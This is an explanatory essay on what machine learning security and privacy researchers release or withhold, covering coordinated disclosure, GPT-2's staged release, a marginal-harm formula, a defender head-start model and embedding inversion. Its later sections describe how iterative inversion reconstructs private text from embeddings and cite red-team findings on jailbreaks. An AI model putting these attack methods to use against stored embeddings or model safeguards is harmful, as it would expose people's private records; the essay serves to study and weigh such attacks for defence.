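# Deciding what to withhold in machine learning security and privacy research: embeddings, data, code and attack tools

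## What researchers withhold, and where the practice comes from

Much research on the security and privacy of machine learning consists of building attacks. Researchers show that a system leaks information or misbehaves under conditions an attacker could create, and they publish the demonstration so that others can check it and design defences. Besides the paper, this work produces artefacts such as code, datasets, trained models, prompts and logs. Many of these are dual use, meaning they can be used for protection or research but also to cause harm, so the team has to decide which to release, when, and to whom.

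*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) is an example of a study that released some of its materials and withheld others. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, image or record, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Search systems and chatbots keep embeddings in large databases, and their operators commonly assume that nobody can recover the original text from them. Elaasar and Lopes tested that assumption on commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral, using embedding inversion, which reconstructs all or part of the original input from its embedding. It worked often enough to be a privacy problem. They published the paper and their training and evaluation code, but withheld the trained inversion models and the attack tooling. Training the models for the OpenAI embeddings had taken about 62 hours on five professional graphics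 cards. A stranger with the released code and similar hardware could presumably train them again, so withholding the models makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

### The artefacts and their users

| Artefact | What it is | Who needs it, and for what | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The programs that run the attack, train models or compute the results | Reviewers who rerun the study; defenders who test their own systems | A working tool without the labour of writing it |
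| Data | The records on which the attack was trained or tried | Researchers who check the figures or compare another attack on the same records | The records themselves, if they concern real people |
| Embeddings | The lists of numbers computed from those records | Researchers who lack the money to recompute them or the permission to hold the raw text | The raw text, wherever inversion works |
| Model weights | The numbers that a neural network learns in training | Researchers who cannot afford the training | An attack that is ready to run |
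| Prompts | The written instructions to a language model | Anyone who repeats a study in which the model does the work; providers who want to block it | Sometimes the entire attack |
| Logs and outputs | The record of each run, with whatever the attack recovered | Auditors who check that the reported successes happened | Recovered secrets and identities |

Researchers also decide whether to publish the paper itself, since a detailed enough description can replace the code. But in recent attack research, teams usually publish the paper and argue about whether to release the rest.

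What researchers withhold depends on the study. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) examines private information leaked by code-writing models. The models' outputs are the most sensitive part of that work, and the public version omits the raw private strings, the intermediate artefacts and the code. Researchers can also release part of an artefact and withhold the rest. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models reveal dangerous biomedical detail, releases its prompts only as redacted templates, with placeholders for the operational parameters. The scoring rubric, analysis code and aggregate results are public, while access to the sensitive material is restricted.

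*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks and finds them evenly split, with 27 releasing their source code or prompts and 27 withholding them. In the papers that withheld them, the review detected no other concrete countermeasure. Even counting generic defensive advice, only 26% of these papers described countermeasures, compared with 41% of the papers that released their code or prompts. This is a little worrying, because keeping code private does nothing to protect people whose systems are already exposed.

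### Notifying, delaying and withholding

People tend to use "responsible disclosure" for three different acts. Notifying means telling whoever can fix the problem. Delaying means postponing publication, usually to give those people time to act. The embargo is the period when they know about the problem and the public does not. Withholding means publishing the finding without some of its artefacts, temporarily or permanently.

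In *Neighborhood Watch*, Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026) studied synthetic health data, which consists of artificial patient records that a program generates from real ones so that hospitals can share them. Three popular methods build each artificial record by blending similar real records, and the team showed that an outsider could sometimes reconstruct the real ones. They notified the companies concerned and waited 90 days before publishing, which gave the companies a chance to change their products and could help protect future patients. They also withheld the code for the reconstruction attack, because vulnerable health data was already public and a delay could not protect the patients whose records it was based on.

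Notifying a company, publishing a finding and withholding its details are separate decisions. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) re-identified participants in a set of interviews published by the AI company Anthropic. The author told Anthropic within a day of the dataset's release and later published the finding without the detailed prompts. The paper justifies publication by its limited marginal risk (the harm a release adds to what would happen without it), since the tools are widely available and a motivated attacker could find the method alone. It also gives the ease of the attack as the reason for withholding the prompts. These arguments are compatible only because they concern different people: the paper teaches a motivated attacker little, while someone merely curious could do a good deal with the prompts.

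### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

The custom of notifying first comes from software security, where people disagreed for years about what someone who finds a flaw owes the program's maker. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC, the oldest organisation that coordinates reports of software flaws, sets out the positions in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* Under "no disclosure", everything stays private, which some vendors prefer. Under "full disclosure", the finder publishes everything at once, including working proof-of-concept code, so that customers know about the flaw and can demand a repair.

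Supporters of full disclosure had a reasonable grievance. Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, noted that some vendors ignored reports or repaired flaws secretly for fear of bad publicity, and that some people who found flaws wanted to force such vendors to act. Their draft proposed a compromise in which the finder notifies the vendor, the vendor confirms receipt and reproduces the flaw, the vendor develops a patch and others test it, and the parties then release the information together with the fix. A neutral coordinator can help if the two sides disagree. They submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, in February 2002 and withdrew it the next month, as Fisher (2002) reported in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*.

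The practice continued without the standard, and CERT/CC now calls it coordinated disclosure because "responsible" directs attention to who is good and who is bad. The researcher keeps quiet for an agreed or announced period. If the vendor does not respond, the researcher may publish when the period ends. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces today's disclosure processes to early barriers against security research, and adds that researchers still face legal and reputational attacks over their work.

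CERT/CC also describes "limited disclosure", in which the finder publishes the flaw but withholds the proof of concept or other technical details. This is the closest precedent for what machine learning researchers do. In software, though, the purpose is to slow attackers down until a fix is ready and in use, so the withholding has a natural end.

### Where the model fits machine learning badly

Coordinated disclosure works best when one identifiable owner can issue a patch for a definite flaw. Machine learning often lacks all of these.

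The most practical difficulty is that a flaw may have no owner who can fix it, or may have several. Of the three synthetic-data methods in *Neighborhood Watch*, two form the basis of commercial products, but the third, SMOTE, is a published algorithm that anyone can program, so nobody can fix it for all its users. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that organisations that receive reports do not pass them on by default. When an attack works on many companies' models, the person who found it has to write to each company separately.

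A patch may not exist either. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, records a long discussion of the "unpatchability" of AI vulnerabilities and how it affects a disclosure process that keeps vulnerabilities secret until they are patched. Embedding inversion is an example, because it exploits the same information about a text's meaning that makes embeddings useful. An operator can add noise to the embeddings or restrict access to the database, but neither measure protects a copy that has already leaked.

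A software bug is usually either present or absent in a given version, but an attack on a model succeeds at a rate that varies with the inputs and the method. Elaasar and Lopes recovered health-related instructions from one OpenAI embedding model about twice as often as general ones, and they warn that their figures cover a single attack configuration. A vendor who receives such a report cannot easily tell when the problem is gone. Official catalogues long reflected this mismatch. As of September 2022, only one known entry in the US National Vulnerability Database discussed a vulnerability in a machine learning model, according to the workshop report.

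The old procedure still suits some cases, such as the interview dataset, which Anthropic alone controlled and could change or remove. But when no fix is coming, an embargo has no obvious end date, and a team that withholds code until the flaw is fixed may never release it.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

The best-known case of withholding in machine learning came from outside attack research. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with a page or more of mostly coherent English. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) came with a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use the model at scale to impersonate others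 and to produce misleading news, abuse and spam.

OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It said it was unsure the decision was right and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. The term "responsible disclosure" came from computer security and fitted less well, since there was no vendor to notify and no patch could stop readers from believing what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, later made this their main criticism of the analogy, because social habits are harder to repair than software. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to gain time for debate.

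Objections came quickly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It said the decision shut out independent researchers who could have studied those risks, while powerful actors could rebuild the model anyway. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discussed accusations that the company was seeking hype. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted the day after the announcement, made a case for release but did not claim to have the answer. In support of withholding the full model, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered misuse before releasing their models.

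In May OpenAI began calling its approach "staged release", which meant releasing artefacts in steps, with time between them to observe the effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes those intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The February model had 124 million parameters (OpenAI first gave the figure as 117 million), the May model had 355 million, and the August model had 774 million. The May release also included a dataset of GPT-2's outputs for people working on detection. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the unreleased full model to partner institutions for study. One of them, Cornell University, examined how readily people believed the generated text.

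The partners' results were mixed. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. It said that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it announced the release of the next GPT-2 model in the same post.

By then other people had rebuilt GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model of the full size. Google had lent him the computing power, and he had spent around 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own. He wrote that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to. In his *Addendum*, he conceded that the model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups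 that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, and the academic team behind Grover, a similar text generator, had adopted staged releases of their own. The full-size model therefore stayed unreleased for about six months, but this depended on the goodwill of people who could have released their own versions.

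In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues rebuilt the full-size GPT-2 and released the weights while OpenAI was still withholding its own. They put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Gokaslan and Cohen, master's students at Brown University, had no earlier experience with language models, and argued that many other people could therefore do the same. They also argued that large models were the best available means of countering machine-written text. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for delaying release by several months.

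OpenAI released the full model in November, with code and a detector. Larger language models had appeared since August, but the company said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. In Cornell's survey, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, from the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and from the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used on its own.

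It is hard to tell what the nine-month delay achieved. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" but conceded that it could not know of every threat, and it could have observed the same thing whether the delay had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. The clearest gain was evidence, since the EFF's complaint about the missing risk assessment was fair in February and much less so in November. Withholding the model was always a temporary barrier. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that training a model at least as good took three hours and about $73 in January 2026.

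### The guidance that followed

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, began working with OpenAI on publication norms during the GPT-2 release. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences, and make it normal to discuss those consequences. Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project and commend people who point out bad ones. Conferences should have peer reviewers assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and should set up a separate review by a wider range of experts for papers that seem risky.

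For risky papers, the white paper suggests redaction, staged release, or giving only vetted people access to the code. It singles out papers that demonstrate attacks, whose authors need to warn others without supplying the means to attack. It also acknowledges weaknesses in its own approach. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding work for safety or to protect valuable technology, and authors will disclose fewer risks if reviewers punish them for doing so.

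*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) gives language technology researchers more specific advice on attack research. It recommends contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and releasing proof-of-concept code where appropriate. It argues that releasing code helps defenders, who are short of time, while malicious people will always find time to rebuild an attack. It advises researchers who withhold code to explain why in the paper and to consider whether the finding should still be made public.

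### The order of a release decision

A team with a working attack decides what to withhold in a largely fixed order, because the steps depend on one another. The team first estimates how much each artefact would add to harm and to defence, compared with what attackers and defenders could obtain without it. It then checks the terms on its data, because an agreement or a privacy law can rule out a release that looks beneficial. Notification has to come while the finding is still private, and the response may change the estimate. If a company can repair the flaw within a month, for example, much of the reason for withholding the code disappears after that month.

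The team can sensibly choose how to release each artefact only after this. It may publish the artefact in full, in part or after a delay, or offer restricted access, giving it only to approved applicants, usually under written terms. Withholding anything makes the result harder to verify, so the team must then arrange another way for outsiders to check the work. Finally, it justifies these decisions to reviewers, whose conferences may ask for both openness and restraint in the same submission form.

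## Estimating what a release would add to harm and to defence

A publication can help one reader carry out an attack and another prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe built their 2020 framework to judge which effect is likely to be larger. They expect the answer to vary between fields and break the question into factors that a team can examine separately.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

They begin with what attackers would know without the publication, which they call counterfactual possession. Publication gives attackers little if they would discover the same thing independently or learn it from one another. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are withholding their methods. But if two laboratories found such weaknesses in recent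 months, others probably can too, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones.

Attackers also need the skill to understand what they read and whatever computing power, data or access the attack requires. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses, reports that academic research focuses on sophisticated attacks while real attackers mostly use simple ones. Handwritten jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, circulate on forums much more widely than the strings of characters that researchers compute for the same purpose. Releasing a mathematically sophisticated attack may therefore add less to misuse than releasing a handwritten jailbreak.

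Defenders also need to be able to use what is released, and often they can't. A small clinic that stores patient records as embeddings gains little from attack code if nobody there can run it.

Shevlane and Dafoe's remaining factors are how many more people will look for a solution once they know about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how difficult or costly it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. A team cannot be sure that others will look for a solution. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards attack papers more than defences, although it accepts that attacks may deserve more attention where researchers do not yet understand the threats. Even when a solution exists, adopting it can take time. In the cryptography case, replacement standards without the weaknesses already exist, but Anthropic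 and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to them.

Shevlane and Dafoe leave out "counterfactual publication", the chance that another researcher will soon publish the same result. A team that counts this chance can excuse almost any release, and if every team reasons this way, nobody withholds anything.

### Why software flaws may be a poor model

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software vulnerabilities often favours defence, but they object that AI researchers borrowed this conclusion along with the vocabulary. A software flaw exists before anyone publishes it, attackers may already be looking for it, and the vendor can usually write a patch and send it to users. *PoCEvolve* (2026) reports that, among 26,803 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities with a retrievable patch on GitHub, developers had committed the fix before disclosure in 97.1%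 of cases, by a median of 18 days. The sample excludes flaws that nobody fixed, so the figure reflects the most favourable cases.

AI research often gives people a new capability instead of revealing an existing flaw, so attackers are less likely to have it already. The weak point may also be a human habit that no software patch can change, as with GPT-2. Trusting a familiar voice on the telephone is another such habit.

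Attacks on machine learning systems fall between these cases. A chatbot that reveals one customer's messages to another has an ordinary bug that its operator can fix, but embedding inversion has no such fix. A team therefore has to assess the factors for its own finding rather than rely on the usual result for software.

### A formula for marginal harm

The factors indicate a direction, but choosing between artefacts requires at least a rough idea of size. A simple formula for the harm that a release adds is:

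**marginal harm = would-be misusers × (success rate with the artefact − success rate without it) × harm per success**

The team weighs the harm a release would add against its value to defenders and to science. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a fuller version of this harm estimate for nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per success, first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers who use it. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

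The numbers below are purely illustrative. They assume that each misuser tries once.

| Situation | Misusers | Success without release | Success with release | Change in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable is public | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 30 more |
| A similar tool is already public | 1,000 | 4.5% | 5% | 5 more |
| A similar tool is public, but the release attracts 500 new misusers | 1,000, rising to 1,500 | 4.5% | 5% | 30 more |
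| A similar tool is public, and the release leads defenders to fix half the targets | 1,000 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 20 fewer |

The artefact is equally powerful in the first two rows, which differ only in the tools that misusers already have. A high success rate in a paper is therefore not enough to justify withholding anything. The simple formula does not cover the third row, because a release can also change how many people attempt misuse. An easy-to-use, well-publicised tool might do this even if it works no better than existing ones. In the last row the release lowers the total, because the fixes protect people against the old tool as well as the new one. The example assumes that defenders would not have acted without the release, which is often the point in dispute.

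The success rate with the artefact is the easiest input to find, because the team has usually measured it. To estimate the rate without it, the team can run the best public tool on the same targets. Few people do this, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations of openly released models still lack a systematic comparison with what is already available. Small errors matter. If the 4.5% in the second row could be anything from 4% to 5%, the release could add anywhere from ten incidents to none.

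Harm per success has no natural unit. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026) sorts the harm in real privacy incidents into categories that include physical, psychological, economic and reputational harm, discrimination and loss of autonomy. Adding the harm of losing a job to the harm of being stalked at home requires a value judgement, so it seems better to report the kinds of harm separately than to convert them all into money.

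The number of would-be misusers is the hardest input to estimate, because laboratory experiments can't reveal it. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which must lie between zero and one. A team can avoid part of the problem by comparing artefacts. If the code and the trained model would attract the same people, their number cancels out of the comparison, and the team can rank the two releases without knowing it.

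*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) suggests measuring the marginal risk of an open release against a more restricted release as well as against no release, and checking how well the restrictions work in practice. A team that has already decided to publish its code, for example, would estimate how much releasing the trained model adds to harm and to defence beyond what the code already adds.

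An estimate also goes out of date. As public tools improve, the success rate without the artefact rises, and the reason for withholding it may disappear within months. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting explicit triggers for a new evaluation, because a comparison at release does not establish what people will later do with a model.

### What the factors imply for each artefact

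The effect of releasing **attack code** depends largely on whether a competent programmer could rebuild it from the paper. If so, the code mainly helps people who are less competent or less patient, including many defenders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites tools that detect software vulnerabilities as an example of defensive work that may also help attackers, and leaves open the question of how to tilt the balance towards defence. The case for release is strongest when operators can run the code against their own systems and make changes based on the results.

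A **trained attack model** removes the need for computing power as well as labour, so releasing one has the most effect when training is expensive. The cost of training Elaasar and Lopes's inversion models, for example, would stop a curious individual but would be unlikely to stop a company or a criminal group. Releasing such a model therefore mainly gives people with less money an attack that better-funded groups could already carry out. It also helps defenders with small budgets, but a team can often help them without releasing the model by running the test on request.

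**Prompts** take almost no skill or equipment to use, and a model's provider can quickly block a particular wording. Attackers could write a short, obvious prompt themselves, so publishing one adds little. A long chain of instructions that took months to refine is closer to attack code, though anyone can paste it into a chatbot.

**Scraped data** about real people does badly on nearly every factor. A release would give attackers the researchers' matching and labels, as well as pages that their owners have since deleted, although attackers could often collect the other pages themselves. Other scientists would benefit, but the people in the records would gain almost nothing and could not undo the exposure.

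Aggregate results usually carry the least risk and support a paper's main claim. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) releases anonymised outcomes and reproducible analyses, but withholds the private targets, exploit instructions, patches and full records of what the AI agents did. It acknowledges that outsiders therefore cannot rerun the experiments independently. Aggregate results can still help an attacker, for example if a table of success rates by product shows which product to attack first.

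### The case for openness

Computer security researchers have long distrusted secrecy as a protection. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later told designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. Relying on hiding how a system works to protect it is called "security by obscurity".

According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, because the attacker must first find out how it operates. Secrecy becomes a problem when it is the main defence, because it gives the owner false confidence and keeps away the outsiders who would have found the mistakes. When researchers do find a flaw, the danger comes from the flaw, which remains whether or not they publish the attack, and publication teaches other designers to avoid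 it.

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* argues that secrecy is much less effective when attackers can easily probe a defence many times and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms. This applies to a commercial embedding model, which anyone with an account can query thousands of times, but not to a dataset on a disconnected disk. An attacker can rediscover a method by experiment but cannot recover a stranger's medical record that way, so the argument against secrecy supports releasing methods much more than it supports releasing data.

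Defenders also need working examples, because a written warning may be wrong or may concern a version that nobody uses any more. They can check the warning with a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates the flaw. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a defender's account from an institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, argues that this matters more now that AI agents produce so many reports. If an agent claims to have found a flaw and its demonstration fails, nobody has to spend time investigating the report.

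Defenders can also use public proofs of concept. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that converts them into rules for detecting the same attacks in a computer's logs. For 33 of the 45 vulnerabilities evaluated, a proof of concept was public a median of 22 days before the first published detection rule. The proofs of concept gave rule writers material to work from, which is a fair argument for openness, but attackers had the same material during that gap, when defenders had no published rule.

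In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues that withholding exploit code deprives only defenders, because well-funded attackers, such as groups working for governments, write their own. He admits that publishing code also does harm. In December 2025 attackers used a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used web technology, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. He also concedes that unskilled people run published code they do not understand.

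How far McKee's argument carries over to privacy depends on who the likely attackers are. An intelligence service can probably reproduce a re-identification method on its own, but a violent former partner or a suspicious employer, who may be interested in only one person, probably cannot. Releasing the method could therefore expose their victims to added harm, even if a government could already have found them.

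*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of a software vulnerability made attacks come earlier in its life but left their total volume unchanged. The effect was larger in periods when people reported many vulnerabilities, perhaps because attackers choose moments when security staff are busy. An earlier attack may do little extra damage if a fix is ready, but it matters a great deal if the fix takes months.

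### Harms that nobody can patch

The best reply to the case for openness is that many privacy harms cannot be patched. As *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (2026) notes, an iris cannot be replaced like a stolen password, and a leaked iris template can link a person's records across databases. Genetic data also exposes people who never consented to a test. *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025) points out that one person's test can reveal traits of relatives, including children not yet born.

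Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015), in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, argue that nobody can take released data back, and that it becomes easier to re-identify as techniques improve and other datasets appear. They make an exception for release methods with provable privacy properties. In terms of the formula, the success rate falls towards zero for a repaired software flaw but can keep rising for released personal records. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a release adds 30 incidents a year. If it discloses a software flaw and everyone installs a patch after three months, the total is about eight. If it consists of personal records, the 30 incidents recur every year for as long as the records matter to anyone.

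The history of anonymisation gives good evidence both for publishing attacks and for withholding data. From the late 1990s, researchers identified people in supposedly anonymous data, including records published by AOL and Netflix. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* recounts that experts had voiced doubts well before this, but that organisations took the risk seriously only after seeing attacks that worked. Once released, the data stayed public. A team can apply both lessons by publishing its method in detail and withholding the records.

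### A model of giving defenders a head start

A team can give an artefact to defenders first, as a middle option between releasing it to everyone and withholding it entirely. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to estimate what such a head start is worth. It analyses the case of an AI company whose new model is good at finding software flaws, but a research team with a powerful attack tool faces much the same choice.

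In the model, the company moves first and chooses how many weeks only defenders will have the new AI model. It can also release the AI model to both sides at once or withhold it from both. Attackers and defenders then race over one to three flaws for up to 48 weeks. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has. A shipped patch takes about nine weeks to reach every user, and until then a working exploit does damage in proportion to the share of systems still unpatched.

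A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimated these probabilities for several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. If both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7.1 weeks to find one flaw and build an exploit (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), while a defender needs about 10.2 weeks to ship a patch (1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus a week for shipping). If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, they need about 11.7 weeks, so the defender finishes first on average.

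The company's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. With two flaws, the company's best choice for Mythos Preview was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 compared with immediate public release. Upgrading both attackers and defenders from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders' welfare almost unchanged. Some period of early access for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of random draws of the success probabilities within their estimated uncertainty.

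The direction of this result is more believable than the figure of 24 weeks. With one flaw instead of two, the best period was only 12 weeks. The cost of delay is an assumption, since no public data exists for it, and a higher cost shortens the period. The success probabilities came from five simulated experts, but one language model, GPT-5.1, played all five and based its estimates on benchmark results, so the five opinions are not independent. Murray and colleagues, who used both simulated and human experts, found that the simulated ones expressed less uncertainty, so the estimate of 80% to 95% is probably too confident.

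Some of the assumptions favour the defenders. Defenders can see exactly how far the attackers have got, which Landolt and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, and attackers never obtain the new model early through a leak or from a rival company. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between companies and differences among defenders to future work. Other assumptions make the harm look worse, since the attackers care only about damage and not about their own costs. The analysis omits the value of letting other scientists check the work.

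Project Glasswing provides some evidence on the effect of a real head start. Anthropic launched it in April 2026, giving a group of large US organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these organisations with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

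The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, so the share fell only because there were more disclosures. Doubling the disclosures would by itself halve the share. Mosk's results are still evidence against the fear that more disclosure would bring more attacks, but they do not show that attackers had fewer successes. Anthropic also chose the firms, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

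Early access put independent researchers outside the programme at a disadvantage. After the launch, those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in it and turned to other companies' software. The firms with the best tool therefore lost some outside scrutiny. A team that shares an attack tool only with selected companies may have the same effect on a smaller scale.

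*The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that defenders can eventually ship a patch that every user installs, and for many privacy attacks this is its most important assumption. In its model, defenders can reduce the damage only by patching, so without a patch early access gives them no advantage. Delaying release still keeps attackers on the older tool for longer, but withholding the new tool from both sides would do that equally well. A team should therefore ask what defenders would do with an early copy before offering them one. An operator who can delete old embeddings or restrict access to a database can use the extra time, but a person whose records are already in circulation cannot.

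## Testing what embeddings reveal before sharing them

A team that cannot publish medical questions or private messages may want to publish embeddings of them instead. Song and Raghunathan (2020) explained in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* that embeddings seem "safer" to share than raw data because each one is "simply a vector of real numbers", meaning an ordered list of them. Some system designers had already proposed computing embeddings on the user's device and sending only the embeddings to a service provider.

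People cannot read an embedding, but it has to record what a text is about to be useful. It also has more than enough room to hold all of a short text. A 70-character question takes up about 70 bytes, while an embedding of 1,536 numbers in the usual 32-bit format takes up about 6,000.

### What an attacker can learn

The most direct attack is inversion. Song and Raghunathan used it on popular embedding models to recover between 50% and 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding, though not their order.

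An attacker can also infer a sensitive attribute that the text never states, such as who wrote it. Song and Raghunathan used only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, and identified which of hundreds of people wrote a sentence 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods based on writing style. Deleting names from the text before embedding it would not prevent this.

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Song and Raghunathan did about 30% better than random guessing, and the leak mainly affected unusual texts. The risk is greatest for a team that releases an embedding model, such as a hospital that trained one on its own notes, and lower for a team that releases only vectors from somebody else's model.

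Someone who suspects what a record says can link its embedding to that text without reconstructing the record. They embed the suspected text with the same model and look for a nearly identical vector. This works even on passages too long to invert, and a similar comparison can help match one person's writing under two names.

### How iterative inversion works

Most recent results build on vec2text, a method that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker has a vector, knows which model produced it and can run that model on any text. A language model called the inverter turns the vector into a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the target vector. A second language model, the corrector, then writes a better guess, and the attacker repeats the process until the two vectors stop getting closer. If *e* is the target vector, φ the embedding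 model, C the corrector and *x*ₜ the guess after *t* rounds, each round computes:

**xₜ₊₁ = C(e, φ(xₜ), e − φ(xₜ), xₜ)**

The difference *e* − φ(*x*ₜ) helps because it indicates how the guess is wrong. Suppose the original is a question about diabetes symptoms and the guess is a question about asthma symptoms. The difference points roughly from asthma towards diabetes, and the corrector has learned from many training examples which change of wording produces such a difference.

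In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the 2023 results with their own rerun. The texts were cut to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and embedded with an open model called GTR-base. In the 2023 results, the attack's first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, the attack recovered 40.6% of the texts exactly, and it recovered 92% when the attacker also kept several candidate texts at each round. The rerun reached 94% with the same method. Seputis and colleagues confirmed the measurements using the inversion models that Morris and colleagues had released, but did not repeat the training.

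Seputis and colleagues had less success reproducing the results for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The 2023 paper reported exact recovery of 60.9% of 32-token texts, while the rerun recovered only 4.8%. Morris and colleagues had not released the inversion model they trained for texts of that length, so Seputis and colleagues had to substitute one trained for up to 128 tokens. They did have the right model for texts of about 81 tokens, and there both studies recovered about 8%. Without the missing model, they could not check the 60.9% figure, one of the paper's most striking. A team testing its own data with an inversion model trained for another length could also get a falsely reassuring result.

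Text can be recovered from its embedding even when it has no clear meaning. The 128-token model, which had no special training on passwords, recovered 36% of easy passwords from a leaked collection, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The GTR-base inversion model recovered none, and Seputis and colleagues could not explain why.

### Recovery from current commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes tested two commercial models and added GTR-base for comparison. They used 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed at most five rounds of correction with one candidate at a time. They counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

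| Category | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
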